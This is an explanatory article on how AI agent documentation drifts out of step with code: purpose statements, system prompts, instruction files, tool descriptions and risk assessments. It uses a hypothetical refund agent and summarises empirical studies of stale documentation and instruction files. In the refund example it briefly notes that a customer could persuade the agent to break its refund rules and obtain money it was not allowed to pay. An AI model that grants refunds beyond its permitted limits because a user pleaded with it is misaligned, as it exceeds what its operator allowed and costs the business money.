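# Keeping AI agent specifications, system prompts and governance documents consistent over time

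## Which documents describe an AI agent, and how can they come to disagree?

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to carry out tasks, such as repairing a program or answering a shop's customers. The people who build, buy and supervise an agent know it largely through written texts. One text states the agent's purpose. Others contain instructions for the model, describe the tools it can use, or record why somebody approved it. Different people write these texts and revise them at different times. For example, a developer may raise a limit in the code, but the risk assessment will still mention the old limit until another department does its yearly review.

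In this way, the texts increasingly disagree with one another and with the running agent, a problem called drift. Software engineers encountered it long before language models, in manuals and code comments that no longer matched the program. An outdated manual misleads its human readers but doesn't change how the program runs. An agent, however, reads part of its own documentation and acts on it, so an error there can change what the agent does.

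### The four layers

A *purpose statement* sets out what an agent is for and what it may not do. The organisation that builds or sells the agent usually writes it for customers, its own staff and sometimes regulators. It has legal weight in the European Union. The European Commission's *Article 3* page, which reproduces the AI Act's definitions, ties a system's "intended purpose" to what its provider specifies in the instructions for use, the technical documentation and the sales material, so an advertisement can be part of the purpose statement. The people who write the prompt and assess the risks start from the stated purpose, so if it is wrong, their work may be wrong too, however careful they are.

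Companies that develop the underlying models publish broader statements of the same sort. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and conduct that the AI company Anthropic intends for its Claude models. The text is chiefly for Claude to read, and Anthropic uses it in training. OpenAI's counterpart, the Model Spec, is mainly for human readers, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), although the company also trains its models to follow it.

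A *system prompt* is the set of standing instructions that a model receives before any user message. The business that builds a product on the model usually writes it, and Askell and colleagues call this business the operator. They want Claude to assume that the operator is not in the conversation and that the user may be unable to see the operator's instructions. This means that a mistake in a system prompt may take effect when no person is reading it. System prompts also often leave out the reasons for their instructions. Askell and colleagues give the example of an airline whose prompt forbids any discussion of the weather. They say a new employee would guess that the airline does not want to seem to predict flight delays, and they ask Claude to give operators the same benefit of the doubt. Claude would then also give the benefit of the doubt to a rule whose reason lapsed long ago.

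Coding agents also read *instruction files*, text files such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md that developers keep with a project and that the agent reads at the start of each session. Developers write most of this text, but agents can write some of it. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes a command with which Claude drafts the file after examining the project, and an "auto memory" in which Claude keeps notes on its users' corrections. Treude and Baltes (2026) explain in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development* that a wrong line in such a file may lead the model to call a function that no longer exists or follow a convention that the team abandoned months ago, possibly without any error appearing. Mismatches in code are soon found because compilers and automated tests check it continually, but nothing comparable checks the text of instruction files.

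Instead of a tool's code, the model reads a *tool description*, which contains the tool's name, its input format and an explanation. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a "harness", which is all the software around the model, including the tools it uses to act. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for offering tools to agents, a server supplies the descriptions, and the model can find and call the tools on its own (*Tools* specification, 2026). The developer who writes a description may work for a different company from the one that runs the agent. If the description is wrong, the model may choose the wrong tool, send a request that the code rejects, or never try something the tool could do. MCP servers can send a notice when their list of tools changes, but if a developer changes only the code behind a tool,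 the list stays the same and the server sends no notice.

*Oversight documents* are the texts people use to govern an agent: risk assessments, technical documentation, approval records, and system cards, in which a developer reports on a model's tests and known faults. Risk, legal and compliance staff tend to write them, and managers, auditors and authorities read them. Much of their content repeats the other layers, and somebody has to keep each repeated statement accurate. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists what the AI Act requires in technical documentation, beginning with the system's intended purpose, its version and how it interacts with other software. The agent normally never reads these documents, so an error in them doesn't change its behaviour. Instead, the error misleads the people who decide whether the agent may run, and they approve an agent that differs from the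 one in service.

### A refund agent

Consider an imaginary online shop whose customer-service agent may refund up to 50 euros. The case is an ordinary one; OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* includes a refund agent among its examples. The shop's purpose statement, P, is a single sentence: "The agent answers customers' questions about their orders and may refund up to 50 euros per order." The system prompt has five rules:

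- R1: Look up the order before discussing it.
- R2: Refund only if the goods arrived damaged, late or not at all.
- R3: Never refund more than 50 euros on one order.
- R4: If a customer asks for more than you may refund, pass the conversation to a member of staff.
- R5: Do not promise delivery dates.

The agent has three tools. `look_up_order` fetches an order's contents and delivery status, `issue_refund` pays money back, and `hand_to_staff` passes the conversation to a person. In the MCP format, the model sees the refund tool like this:

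```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "description": "Refund money on one order. Rejects totals above 50 euros per order.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": { "type": "string" },
      "amount": { "type": "number", "description": "Amount in euros" }
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "amount"]
  }
}
```

The model does not see the code behind the tool, which includes the line `MAX_REFUND_PER_ORDER = 50`. The code adds any earlier refunds on the order to the new request and rejects the request if the total exceeds the limit.

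Finally, the head of customer service has signed a one-page risk assessment with four statements:

- A1: The agent may pay a refund to which the customer has no right, by mistake or because the customer has deceived it.
- A2: The most the shop can lose in this way is 50 euros per order.
- A3: The refund tool rejects anything above 50 euros, whatever the model decides.
- A4: A member of staff decides every refund above 50 euros.

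On the day the agent starts work, all these texts agree with one another and with the code.

### Links between the texts

A *trace link* is a recorded connection between two items, but it does not guarantee that they agree. For instance, the shop's developer might note that R3 belongs with the line `MAX_REFUND_PER_ORDER = 50`. Finding links takes some judgement, because connected texts often do different jobs. *Natural Language Processing for Requirements Traceability* (Guo, Steghöfer and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which one text requires a component to put errors on a queue, and another explains what the software does with errors before and after that queue exists. The two are linked because the explanation adds detail on how the software meets the requirement.

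*Traceability* is the ability to follow such links from a purpose to its implementation and back. Guo and colleagues describe it as the ability to trace a software requirement back to sources such as stakeholders' reasons, hazards and regulations, and forward to design, code and tests. A developer who wonders why the refund constant is 50 can go from the code to R3 and then to P. An auditor can go the other way, from A3 to the line of code that makes it true.

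NASA's *SWE-052*, a rule in its software engineering handbook, requires project managers to link requirements in both directions with hazards, design, code and verification, with the exact set depending on the class of software. Following the links forward shows which requirements nobody has built, and following them backward shows "orphans", elements with no matching requirement. If the refund agent had a fourth tool that changed delivery addresses, that tool would be an orphan. NASA would have the team discuss whether it needs the tool and, if so, write the missing requirement.

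A *trace matrix* sets the links out in a table. NIST's *traceability matrix* entry, in the glossary of the US standards agency, defines it as a record of the relationship between two or more products of the development process. The shop's matrix can have one row for each prompt rule:

| Prompt rule | Part of P | Tools | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, look up the order | answers questions | `look_up_order` | none |
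| R2, grounds for a refund | may refund | `look_up_order`, `issue_refund` | A1 |
| R3, limit of 50 euros | up to 50 euros | `issue_refund` | A2, A3 |
| R4, pass on larger requests | up to 50 euros | `hand_to_staff` | A4 |
| R5, no delivery dates | answers questions | none | none |

The gaps in the table are also useful. R5 involves no tool, so compliance with it depends entirely on the model.

### One changed number

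Suppose the shop's management decides that the agent may refund up to 100 euros. A developer changes `MAX_REFUND_PER_ORDER` from 50 to 100, tests the tool and edits no text. Six statements are now wrong:

- P still limits the agent to 50 euros.
- R3 forbids refunds that the management now wants.
- R4, read together with R3, sends requests between 50 and 100 euros to staff, though the agent should now settle them. It contains no number, so a search for "50" would miss it. The matrix would not.
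- The description of `issue_refund` gives 50 euros as the point at which the tool rejects a request, and the true figure is 100.
- A2 puts the largest loss per order at half its real size.
- A3 credits the tool with a safeguard that it no longer provides.

A4 stays true as long as the model follows R3 and R4, but becomes false when somebody corrects those two rules.

Customers would notice no change. When one asks for 80 euros, the model still follows its rules and passes the conversation to staff, so the new limit has no effect and no error appears. If the management had lowered the limit to 25 euros instead, the mistake would have surfaced at the first refund of 40, because the tool would have rejected it. Under the Model Context Protocol, a tool reports this kind of failure, a "business logic error", in its result so that the model can correct itself. A description that overstates what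 a tool allows therefore tends to be discovered in use, while one that understates it can go unnoticed indefinitely. A customer who talks the model out of R3 can also now obtain 100 euros, a risk the shop has not assessed.

The developer might equally have doubled the limit by accident. The mismatch between the texts and the code would be the same, and this time the code would need fixing. Trace links show people what they must compare, but someone who knows what management wants has to decide which side is right.

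### Four kinds of disagreement

The six statements in the list are *stale*, meaning they were true when somebody wrote them and a later change made them false. Treude and Baltes apply the same test to the names of functions and files. They count a reference as stale if the function or file existed in the source code when developers first stored the document and has since disappeared. Each stale statement became false on a specific date because of a specific change. If a link connects that change to the statement, the change can prompt the correction.

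A statement that was *false from the start* has no such date. The risk assessment might have a fifth line, "Staff check a sample of refunds every week", which the author included because the shop planned such checks but never began them. No later change will draw attention to the sentence, and comparing old and new versions of the code will not expose it. The checking program that Treude and Baltes use discards as noise any name that is absent from both versions. To find the error, somebody has to compare the sentence with what the staff do.

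The imaginary author stated a goal as a fact. OpenAI warns against reading its Model Spec as a description of current models, saying it is "not a claim that our models already behave this way perfectly today". The company usually aims the text up to three months ahead of the present, so anyone who read it that way would be wrong in places from the day it was published.

Sometimes *the agent breaks a true rule*. R2 states the shop's policy correctly, yet the agent may refund a customer who changed his mind and pleaded well. Better wording can help, and Anthropic advises developers to write instructions concrete enough to verify. It also warns that Claude treats instruction files as "context, not enforced configuration". To block an action whatever Claude decides, a developer needs a hook, a program that runs before a tool call and can stop it. The shop has a similar safeguard for R3, because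 the refund tool checks the amount. It has none for R2, because no program checks whether goods arrived damaged.

Finally, *two documents can contradict each other*, which a careful reader can discover without running the agent. This can happen, for example, when a repair is left half-finished. If the developer corrects the tool description to 100 euros but forgets R3, the model receives both limits. According to Anthropic, Claude "may pick one arbitrarily" when two instructions conflict. OpenAI ranks instructions by authority, so that its own firmest rules prevail over a developer's or a user's. Such a ranking can settle a conflict between a developer and a user, but it helps little with two instructions of equal rank from the same developer. A contradiction between P and A2 would not reach the model, so a person would have to notice it. Even when documents agree with each other, they may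 not match the code. On the afternoon of the change, the purpose statement, the prompt, the tool description and the risk assessment all gave the limit as 50 euros, but the code allowed 100.

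## How do links between requirements, documentation and code decay in ordinary software?

The shop's developer changed one number and left six statements wrong. Programmers have long made this mistake, and researchers have measured how often it happens by comparing documentation with the names in the code, comments with the lines beside them, code changes with the requests that prompted them, and design rules with the finished program.

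### Names that outlast the code

One way to find stale documentation is to check it for names that no longer appear in the code. Tan, Wagner and Treude (2022), in *Detecting Outdated Code Element References in Software Repository Documentation*, built a program called DOCER to do this and studied README files and wiki pages on GitHub. Treude and Baltes later ran DOCER on instruction files.

DOCER takes each page separately:

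1. It searches the page for anything that looks like the name of a function, variable or class.
2. It fetches two snapshots of the project's code, one from the time of the page's last edit and one from the present.
3. It counts how often the exact name occurs in each snapshot. If the count has gone from one or more to zero, it reports the reference as outdated.

An installation page in Google's glog project mentioned `DGFLAGS_NAMESPACE` and `fPIC`. When somebody last edited the page, the code contained the first name once and the second 21 times. Developers then renamed one and deleted the other, so neither name remained in the code, but nobody updated the page. After researchers reported the problem, the maintainer deleted the page.

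DOCER misses the fault if somebody corrects a spelling mistake on the page after the name has gone from the code, because the correction moves the older snapshot forward and both counts are then zero. To avoid this, Tan and colleagues also went through the full history of many projects, revision by revision.

Researchers ran DOCER on the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects and on all 2,279 of Google's projects there. The percentages leave out projects that DOCER could not analyse or whose documentation mentioned no name from the code.

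| | Popular projects | Google projects |
|---|---|---|
| References outdated at the time of the study | 3.9% | 2.7% |
| Pages with an outdated reference | 19.2% | 9.7% |
| Projects with an outdated reference | 28.9% | 5.4% |
| Projects with one at some point in their history | 82.3% | 29.7% |
| Average age of references still outdated | 4.7 years | 4.2 years |

Only 3.9% of references were wrong, but more than a quarter of the popular projects had at least one error because their documentation contained about 220 references on average. An agent that reads a whole file at every session will therefore encounter an outdated reference in much more than 3.9% of sessions. The Google projects did better, which the researchers suspect is because most of them are small.

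The 82.3% is probably too high. Developers sometimes delete many files and later restore them, and in the meantime DOCER counts every mention of their contents as outdated. In the popular projects, 23,588 references were outdated at some point, and 17,368 of these (73.6%) later recovered. In 8,271 cases the reference recovered because the name came back into the code, which Tan and colleagues attribute to these mass deletions. If all of those were false alarms, 15,317 real cases remain. Somebody corrected the text or deleted the page in 9,097 of them (59%), and the other 6,220 were still wrong when the study ended. Recovery was often slow, and about 55% of the references that eventually recovered were still outdated after a month.

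Reporting the errors helped only a little. The researchers reported 19 outdated references to 15 active Google projects, whose maintainers fixed five. Four projects welcomed the report, four called it a false alarm and seven had not answered. In one of the false alarms, a setting had disappeared from the code, but people with several versions of Python installed still needed the instruction.

### Comments beside the code

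A comment is a note in the code that a programmer writes for other programmers. It should be the easiest text to keep current, because anyone editing the code can see the comment on the same screen.

*A Large-Scale Empirical Study on Code-Comment Inconsistencies* (Wen, Nagy and colleagues, 2019) examined 3.3 million commits (saved sets of changes) from 1,500 Java projects. *CCISolver* (2025), a paper on repairing comments automatically, still calls it the most extensive study of how code and comments change together. Between 13% and 20% of code changes came with a change to a related comment. The other 80% or so could have introduced an error, but not all did, because many edits don't make a comment less accurate.

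How often developers updated comments depended heavily on the kind of edit. When they changed a method's signature, meaning its name and inputs, they also changed the comment on the surrounding class about two thirds of the time. When they changed a fixed value inside a method, such as the shop's refund limit, they revised the method's comment in 3% of cases and the class comment in 4%. In the Bitcoin program bitcoinj, a developer corrected a misspelt setting that had stopped time limits from working, but an example in a comment kept the wrong spelling until a later commit.

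When developers update a comment because the code changed, they usually do it right away. Wen and colleagues cite earlier work by Fluri and others on three programs, in which 97% of the comment changes that resulted from code changes came in the same revision as the code. A follow-up on eight programs found 90%. These percentages may be somewhat too high, since it is easier to attribute a comment change to a code change when the two arrive together.

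Developers sometimes correct outdated comments late. In one project, a comment used a variable's old name for 20 days after a developer renamed it, and in another, a developer took a year to update the description of a redesigned class. Wen and colleagues also read 500 commits whose messages suggested a comment repair, and 362 of them did concern comments. In 35 of these, a developer corrected a wrong description of what the code does. The researchers generally could not tell whether the description was wrong when written or became wrong later. One was clearly wrong from the start, because a programmer had copied the comment from a similar line that did a different calculation.

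Comments that don't match the code may lead to bugs. *Investigating the Impact of Code Comment Inconsistency on Bug Introducing* (2024) used GPT-3.5 to detect changes that left code and comments inconsistent. These changes were around 1.5 times more likely to lead to a bug than consistent ones. But the mismatched comment may not be the cause, because a programmer in a hurry may both forget to update the comment and make mistakes in the code.

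### Code changes without a recorded reason

Trace links can also be missing from the start. Many projects keep a list of *issues*, which are bug reports and requests for improvements. A developer committing a change can include the issue number in the commit message, so anyone who later wonders why a line exists can look up the issue.

In *Traceability in the Wild*, Rath, Rendall and colleagues (2018) counted the links between commits and issues in six open-source projects, chosen partly because their developers largely followed the practice of linking them. On average, only 60% of a project's commits had a link, and 48% of all commits pooled across the projects had none. About 42% of bug reports and 43% of improvement requests had no linked commit. Some commits need no issue, so these figures overstate the number of links that developers forgot. Typos can also break links. One developer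 typed "GROVY" for "GROOVY" in an issue number, and a program that matches issue numbers would not have connected the commit to the issue.

The share of commits without a link ranged from 4% in one project to 76% in another. All six projects used the same kinds of tools, so the difference probably comes from the teams' habits. At the refund shop, if the link were missing, an auditor who found the limit set to 100 euros couldn't tell whether someone had chosen that number or mistyped it.

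### Design rules and the finished program

An architecture document sets rules for which parts of a program may use which others, for example that the user interface may not read the database directly. These rules resemble an agent's purpose statement and system prompt more than code comments do, because they define what the system may and may not do, and people often write them before the system exists.

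Feilkas, Ratiu and Jürgens (2009), in *The Loss of Architectural Knowledge during System Evolution*, studied three business systems at the reinsurance company Munich Re. They put each architecture document into a form that a program could compare with the code, listed the mismatches and asked the developers whether the document or the code was wrong. Between 9% and 19% of the connections in the code contradicted the document. The developers blamed the document for 72% to 90% of these mismatches and the code for the rest.

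Some passages had never matched the finished system. In one document, the screens did not access the database directly. But when the program starts, the components that normally fetch data are not yet running, so the screens have to fetch some of it themselves. The designers had overlooked this, and the developers discovered it while building the system. They wrote the code accordingly, but nobody corrected the document.

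*Erosão Arquitetural em Perspectiva* (Monteiro, 2014), a doctoral thesis on how programs depart from their design, has a clearer example of rules that were false from the start. Monteiro drew 42 rules from interviews with the developers of two closed-source systems, one of them for the Brazilian federal police. The developers had no written rules that a program could check. A check against the new rules found 388 violations in the code, but the developers called 268 of these (69%) legitimate exceptions. For example, logging code needed access to a part of the program that the rule had closed to outside code. The developers had stated the rules too broadly, and the rules were too new to have gone out of date.

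Monteiro also examined how long known violations last. The developers of Eclipse, a program for writing software, had published automatic reports of broken rules for five years. Of the 372 violations listed before release 3.5, they deliberately removed 134. Of the 229 listed before release 4.3, they removed three and either exempted the other 226 or left them alone; Monteiro does not say how many were exempted. In four other open-source programs, which he followed for nine months, developers regularly removed violations, but the total still grew in the long run. In three of those programs, between 11% and 23% of the removed violations later came back.

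Knowing about a mismatch is evidently not enough to make people fix it. Rosik, Le Gear and colleagues (2010) concluded this in *Assessing Architectural Drift in Commercial Software Development* after watching a small team build a commercial system. The code departed from the intended architecture during the first round of programming, and detecting the mismatches did not by itself lead the team to remove them. According to Monteiro's account, the developers mainly feared the risk of changing the code.

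The architecture description and the code stayed more consistent at Munich Re after the study. The teams stored the corrected description alongside the code, a program compared the two every night, and developers looked at the results each morning. The description stayed accurate for as long as the researchers kept in touch, which was about a year in one project. That project had only four architectural changes in the year, so it was not a hard test of the arrangement.

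### Why texts fall behind

Compilers and tests check only the code, so wrong documentation raises no error. Tan and colleagues say that developers are often unaware that they have made a text outdated. Feilkas and colleagues report something similar about the Munich Re developers, who regarded the document as a relic of the design phase and often didn't remember that it had a passage that needed correcting. When they did know, they put new features and bug fixes first.

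The person who maintains a link also seldom benefits from it. If a developer at the shop records who asked for the 50-euro limit and why, the record may save an auditor a day's work two years later, but the developer gets nothing for it. In *An Analysis of the Requirements Traceability Problem*, Gotel and Finkelstein (1994) drew on studies with more than 100 practitioners. They separated the history of a requirement before it enters the specification from its later use in design and code, and argued that no single solution was likely to cover both.

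*Grand Challenges of Traceability* (Antoniol, Cleland-Huang and colleagues, 2017) reports a discussion among researchers that centred on this delay. A commit that closes an issue is useful immediately, whereas traceability may become useful only when a project applies for certification. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2021) reviewed 63 studies in *The Impact of Traceability on Software Maintenance and Evolution* and concluded that creating and maintaining links is the main cost of traceability. They add that most software organisations hesitate to adopt it because they can't tell whether the benefit is worth the cost. Gotel and Finkelstein hoped that people could produce more of the traceability information as a by-product of their main work. Issue numbers in commit messages come close to this, since developers have to write a message anyway, but Rath and colleagues still found that about half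 of the commits had no issue number.

Finally, code and text often have different owners. Outside contractors wrote most of Munich Re's software, and in two of the three systems none of the original developers remained. In a 2017 survey of open-source developers, cited by Tan and colleagues, 93% had encountered incomplete or outdated documentation, while 60% of contributors rarely or never worked on documentation. The case for this cause is weaker than for the other two. It rests on interviews and common sense, because none of these studies compares teams that own both code and text with teams that own only one.

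Developers who break a rule that is still right most often do so for convenience. Monteiro collected 137 explanations for violations, and in 68 of them the reason was that breaking the rule was easier than the alternative. Another 25 involved ignorance of the rule, and 23 involved lack of time.

### Limits of the evidence

Most of the figures come from open-source projects, many of them popular and written in Java. The studies of closed-source software cover six systems in total. Companies that must show their records to a regulator and companies that make safety-critical software may keep better records.

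The large studies also rely on what a program can look up. DOCER would not detect the shop's change from 50 to 100 euros, because `MAX_REFUND_PER_ORDER` is still in the code. It also cannot verify sentences that name nothing in the code, such as the shop's claim about weekly checks. Purpose statements and risk assessments consist largely of such sentences. The architecture studies come closer to covering them, but these studies are small and depend on developers' opinions of what the design was supposed to be.

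Another difference is that people in these studies had to find and edit every outdated passage themselves. A coding agent can revise the documentation in the same change as the code, with very little extra work. This might slow the decay considerably, but it would not help with a document that the agent cannot open or has no information about.

### Predictions for agents

If the texts around agents decay as ordinary documentation does, studies of agents should find the following:

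1. *People correct a text together with the change or much later, if at all.* Most necessary corrections to prompts and instruction files will arrive in the same commit as the change in the code. Those that people miss will often remain for months or years. This follows from the 90% and 97% of comment changes that came with the code, and from the average age of 4.7 years among the outdated references that Tan and colleagues found.

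2. *Changed limits escape notice more often than changed inputs.* When a developer gives a tool a new input, he will usually revise its description. When he changes a limit, a default or a condition inside the tool, he usually won't. Wen and colleagues found this difference between method signatures and fixed values.

3. *The texts furthest from the code are the worst kept.* Tool descriptions, which often sit in the same file as the code, should be more accurate than instruction files, and instruction files more accurate than risk assessments. The support for this is indirect, since no study measured all these distances on one scale. The best evidence is that the architecture descriptions at Munich Re had gone out of date as separate documents and stayed accurate once the teams kept them with the code and checked them every night.

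4. *Some rules are false from the start.* A good part of the mismatches between an agent's written rules and its behaviour will be the fault of the rule, because its author described a plan or forgot the exceptions. The developers whom Monteiro interviewed excused 69% of the violations of rules they had only just stated, and those at Munich Re blamed the document for at least 72% of the mismatches.

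5. *Many changes have no recorded reason.* Where recording a reason is voluntary, a large share of the changes to prompts and tools will have none, and the share will differ widely between teams. Rath and colleagues found no link for 48% of commits, even in projects that they had chosen for good practice.

6. *A report of a mismatch does not by itself lead to a repair.* Teams that receive a one-off list of errors will leave most of them in place, as the maintainers did with 14 of the 19 outdated references in Google's projects. Teams whose daily work includes the check will do better, as Feilkas and colleagues observed.

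## Do prompts and instruction files go out of date?

Researchers have applied the same kinds of checks to the instruction files that coding agents read, and some have studied prompts inside other programs. These texts go out of date, but so far they contain fewer stale references than older documentation, probably because most are only months old. Many of their errors were there from the first day.

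### Folders and files

The largest check, *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026), examined 3,602 instruction files, mostly AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md and the equivalent file for GitHub Copilot, from 3,346 open-source projects. It covered two kinds of statement. A *path claim* mentions a folder or file in the project, such as a statement that the code for web requests is in `src/server/routes/`. A *dependency rule* forbids one part of a program from using another part or an outside library.

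A program extracted 41,090 path claims and looked for each path in the project. It could not find 2,182 of them (5.3%). Many of these were not errors, because the text was giving an example or naming a folder that exists only after the project is built. The researchers read 180 of the claims whose paths were missing and judged 76 (42%) to be real errors. Multiplying 5.3% by 42% gives an estimated error rate of 2.2%, with a range of 1.9% to 2.6%.

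The same procedure gave 3.5% for the projects' README files, with a margin from 2.7% to 4.6%. The researchers regard the two rates as similar. READMEs also have far fewer paths to get wrong. Only 521 of them mentioned any, usually just one, whereas the instruction files mentioned a median of nine per project. Developers evidently describe their code's layout in more detail to agents than to people.

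About 56% of the real errors were false from the start, and 44% had gone out of date. One file mentioned `skill.md` when the real name was `SKILL.md`. Others described folders that the developers had planned but never created, and some paths seemed to be invented. Agents were not clearly to blame for these. About a quarter of the files bore a visible trace of an agent when developers first saved them, and the program failed to find 4.9% of the paths in those files, compared with 5.5% in the rest.

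### How fast claims go stale

Ghimire and Damian also followed 44,732 path claims that were true when written, including some that developers later deleted. During the study, 1,151 of them (2.6%) went stale. Because some claims were much older than others, the researchers counted in *claim-months* (one claim followed for one month). For every 100 claim-months, 0.99 claims went stale. By the end of the study, developers had corrected or removed 61% of the stale claims.

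For an instruction file with 60 path claims, these rates give the following result over a year:

- 60 claims × 12 months = 720 claim-months
- 720 × 0.99 ÷ 100 = about 7 claims that go stale
- 7 × 39% = about 3 stale claims that nobody corrects

A project with the median of nine claims would have about one stale claim a year.

This calculation assumes that old claims go stale as often as new ones, but newer claims went stale more often. Of the claims that went stale, half did so within 20 days. A short study finds mostly early failures, but that doesn't fully explain the pattern. Judging by the published figures, the researchers followed each claim for 2.6 months on average, so the first week made up at most 9% of the time observed. Yet 34% of the stale claims went stale in that week, and 59% did so in the first month. Ghimire and Damian suggest that developers may still be reorganising the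 code when they write the file.

After the first month, the rate falls to at most about 0.66 per 100 claim-months. At that rate, the file with 60 claims would have about five stale claims after a year instead of seven. This is still an extrapolation, because the median claim was followed for only 1.7 months. The number could rise again if developers add claims, since each new claim has a higher risk in its first month, or if a team reorganises its whole project in the second year, which could make most of the claims wrong at once.

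When developers corrected a stale claim, they usually did so at once. Of the 706 corrections, 61% came in the same commit that moved or deleted the path and 75% came on the same day, while only 8% took more than 30 days. The 445 claims that remained uncorrected had been wrong for a median of 59 days.

Prediction 1 was that most necessary corrections would be made with the code change, and that the rest would often be missing for months or years. The second half fits, as far as such young files can show. The first half was too optimistic, since only about 430 of the 1,151 claims that needed correcting (37%) were corrected in the same commit as the code change. Of the corrections developers did make, 61% were in the same commit, still well below the 90% and 97% that earlier studies found for code comments.

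Developers corrected 73% of the stale claims in AGENTS.md files, 59% in CLAUDE.md files and 43% in Copilot instructions. Claims under a heading about the project's structure went stale about half as fast as claims elsewhere, perhaps because a project's main folders change less often than individual files.

### Stale names in 23% of repositories

Treude and Baltes ran DOCER on instruction files from 356 repositories and found at least one stale name in 82 of them (23.0%). In one Microsoft project, the Copilot instructions still mentioned `tsyringe`, a library the developers had removed.

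Only 230 of the 18,048 tracked references were stale (1.27%). The share of repositories affected was higher because a repository had about 51 references on average and needed only one stale reference to count. If stale references had been spread at random, 48% of repositories would have had at least one. The actual share was lower because stale references were concentrated in fewer repositories. At least half of the affected repositories had only one, but one had 20.

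Both numbers include false alarms. One of the researchers inspected 50 of the flagged references and judged 32 (64%) genuine, 12 false alarms and six unclear. The false alarms were mostly ordinary English words that had once appeared in the code. Removing the false and unclear cases leaves about 0.8% of references stale. If those cases were scattered at random, roughly one repository in six had a genuine stale reference.

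DOCER can also undercount, because its older snapshot came from the day developers first saved the instruction file. It missed any function that they added, described and deleted after that day. Treude and Baltes therefore treat the 23.0% as a sign that the method works, not as an exact measure of how common the problem is.

Ghimire and Damian's 445 uncorrected claims make up 1.1% of the 41,090 paths they checked. The two teams' results are therefore roughly comparable. They used different programs and looked for different things, but both found that about 1% of references were stale. Tan and colleagues had found 3.9% in the READMEs and wikis of popular projects. Those pages had been accumulating errors for years, so the lower figure for instruction files does not mean that developers maintain them better.

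### Rules broken on the day they were written

Dependency rules did much worse than paths. In 115 projects, Ghimire and Damian found 184 rules that a program could check. A language model converted each rule into a precise form, and one of the researchers reviewed every conversion by hand. A program then searched for violations in the code as it stood on the day the developers wrote the rule and at the end of the study.

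The program reported that the code already broke 51 of the rules on the first day. The researchers confirmed 33 of these, or 18% of all the rules. In most of the other cases, the program had misinterpreted the rule or missed an exception. Only four rules held at first and were broken later. The researchers also checked by hand 40 rules that the program had reported as intact and found violations of five, so the true number of broken rules is probably higher.

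In 26 of the 33 confirmed cases, all the offending code was older than the project's first instruction file. The developers had written down the design they wanted. One team told its agent not to use MUI, a library of interface components, although the code used it in 132 places. The team added that it was "actively removing" the library, so a reader could tell that the rule was a goal. Most files didn't include anything to show this. In one, the developers wrote that a folder never imports a module called `aglib`, although its code did so 30 times.

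Some rules that the code contradicts are arguably not false. "Do not use this library" is an order, which can make sense for new code even if the old code ignores it. But a statement that a folder "never imports" something is untrue if the folder does import it. Either way, an agent that reads the rule and then sees 30 counterexamples has to decide whether to follow the rule or the existing code.

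Some rules are false from the start, as predicted (prediction 4). Among dependency rules, this was far more common than decay. The confirmed share of 18% is lower than the shares in the architecture studies, but the figures aren't directly comparable because those studies counted how often developers blamed the rule when the code broke it.

Of 7,480 later commits that could have broken a rule, only 14 did. Five of the 14 had a visible trace of an agent. The violation rate was 0.29% for commits with such a trace and 0.16% for other commits, but with so few cases, the difference may be due to chance.

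### How many files does nobody edit?

A file that nobody edits will eventually go stale if the project keeps changing, so several studies have counted such files. They found that between 18% and 50% of files were never edited.

*Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software* (Mohsenimofidi, Galster and colleagues, 2025) found the highest share. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) covered projects to which agents had already contributed code. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) found the lowest share after surveying every GitHub project in 13 languages with at least 1,000 stars (users' bookmarks) and a change in the previous 90 days.

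| Study | Sample | Time of data | Never edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohsenimofidi and colleagues | 155 AGENTS.md files in popular, mature projects | 2025 | 50% |
| Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues | 2,303 files in projects that use agents | 2025 | 33% to 41%, depending on the tool |
| Ghimire and Damian | 3,602 files in established projects | early 2026 | 38% |
| Zarzycki | about 6,000 projects with instruction files | October 2026 | 18% |

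The age of the files probably explains much of the difference. AGENTS.md only came into use in 2025, so many of the files that Mohsenimofidi and colleagues examined were a few months old at most. A year later, more of them had had time to change. Zarzycki also left out inactive projects, where nobody would be editing the files.

The share of files that never change also depends on how they are counted. Zarzycki combined a project's AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, so an edit to either counted for both. Counted separately, 20% of AGENTS.md files and 32% of CLAUDE.md files had never changed. In projects with both files, CLAUDE.md is often just one line directing the agent to AGENTS.md, so it needs no maintenance.

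Older formats seem to have been updated less often. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Sun and others in which most `.cursorrules` files, an early format for the Cursor editor, never changed after developers added them.

About one fifth is the best current figure for popular, active projects, and the share is likely higher among small or quiet ones. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues read 100 later commits to instruction files. Developers added instructions in 66 of them, changed existing ones in 32 and deleted some in 19, so the files tend to grow. The edits came in bursts, typically about a day apart for Claude Code and Codex files. A frequently edited file can still be out of date, because someone who opens it to add a rule may never check the existing folder list.

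Errors that cause visible trouble are the most likely to get attention. Ghimire and Damian report that the developers Cai and colleagues surveyed changed rules mainly to correct an agent's mistakes. A wrong file path can cause an obvious failure when the agent tries to open the file. But an obsolete convention produces code that works and only looks odd, and a limit that is too low, like the one in the refund shop, produces no error.

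Agents now do some of the maintenance. Zarzycki found a coding agent's signature on 24.5% of the commits that touched these files, and the real share is higher because not every tool adds a signature. This may be one reason so many path corrections are committed with the code.

### Contradictions and missing reasons

Checking names and paths cannot show whether a prompt's instructions are still consistent with each other. Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting in the Wild*, examined this kind of consistency in 1,262 prompt changes from 243 open-source projects, up to August 2024. The prompts were part of ordinary applications and typically had a single purpose, such as writing a database query.

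A language model compared the old and new versions of each prompt and flagged 205 possible contradictions. Two researchers confirmed 15 of them. In eight of these, two instructions conflicted. One prompt asked for chapters of "a meaningful length and not short" and later added "Keep it short!" In another case, a developer changed an instruction to generate code in chunks from 400 lines to 150, but the last line of the prompt still asked for "the next 400 lines".

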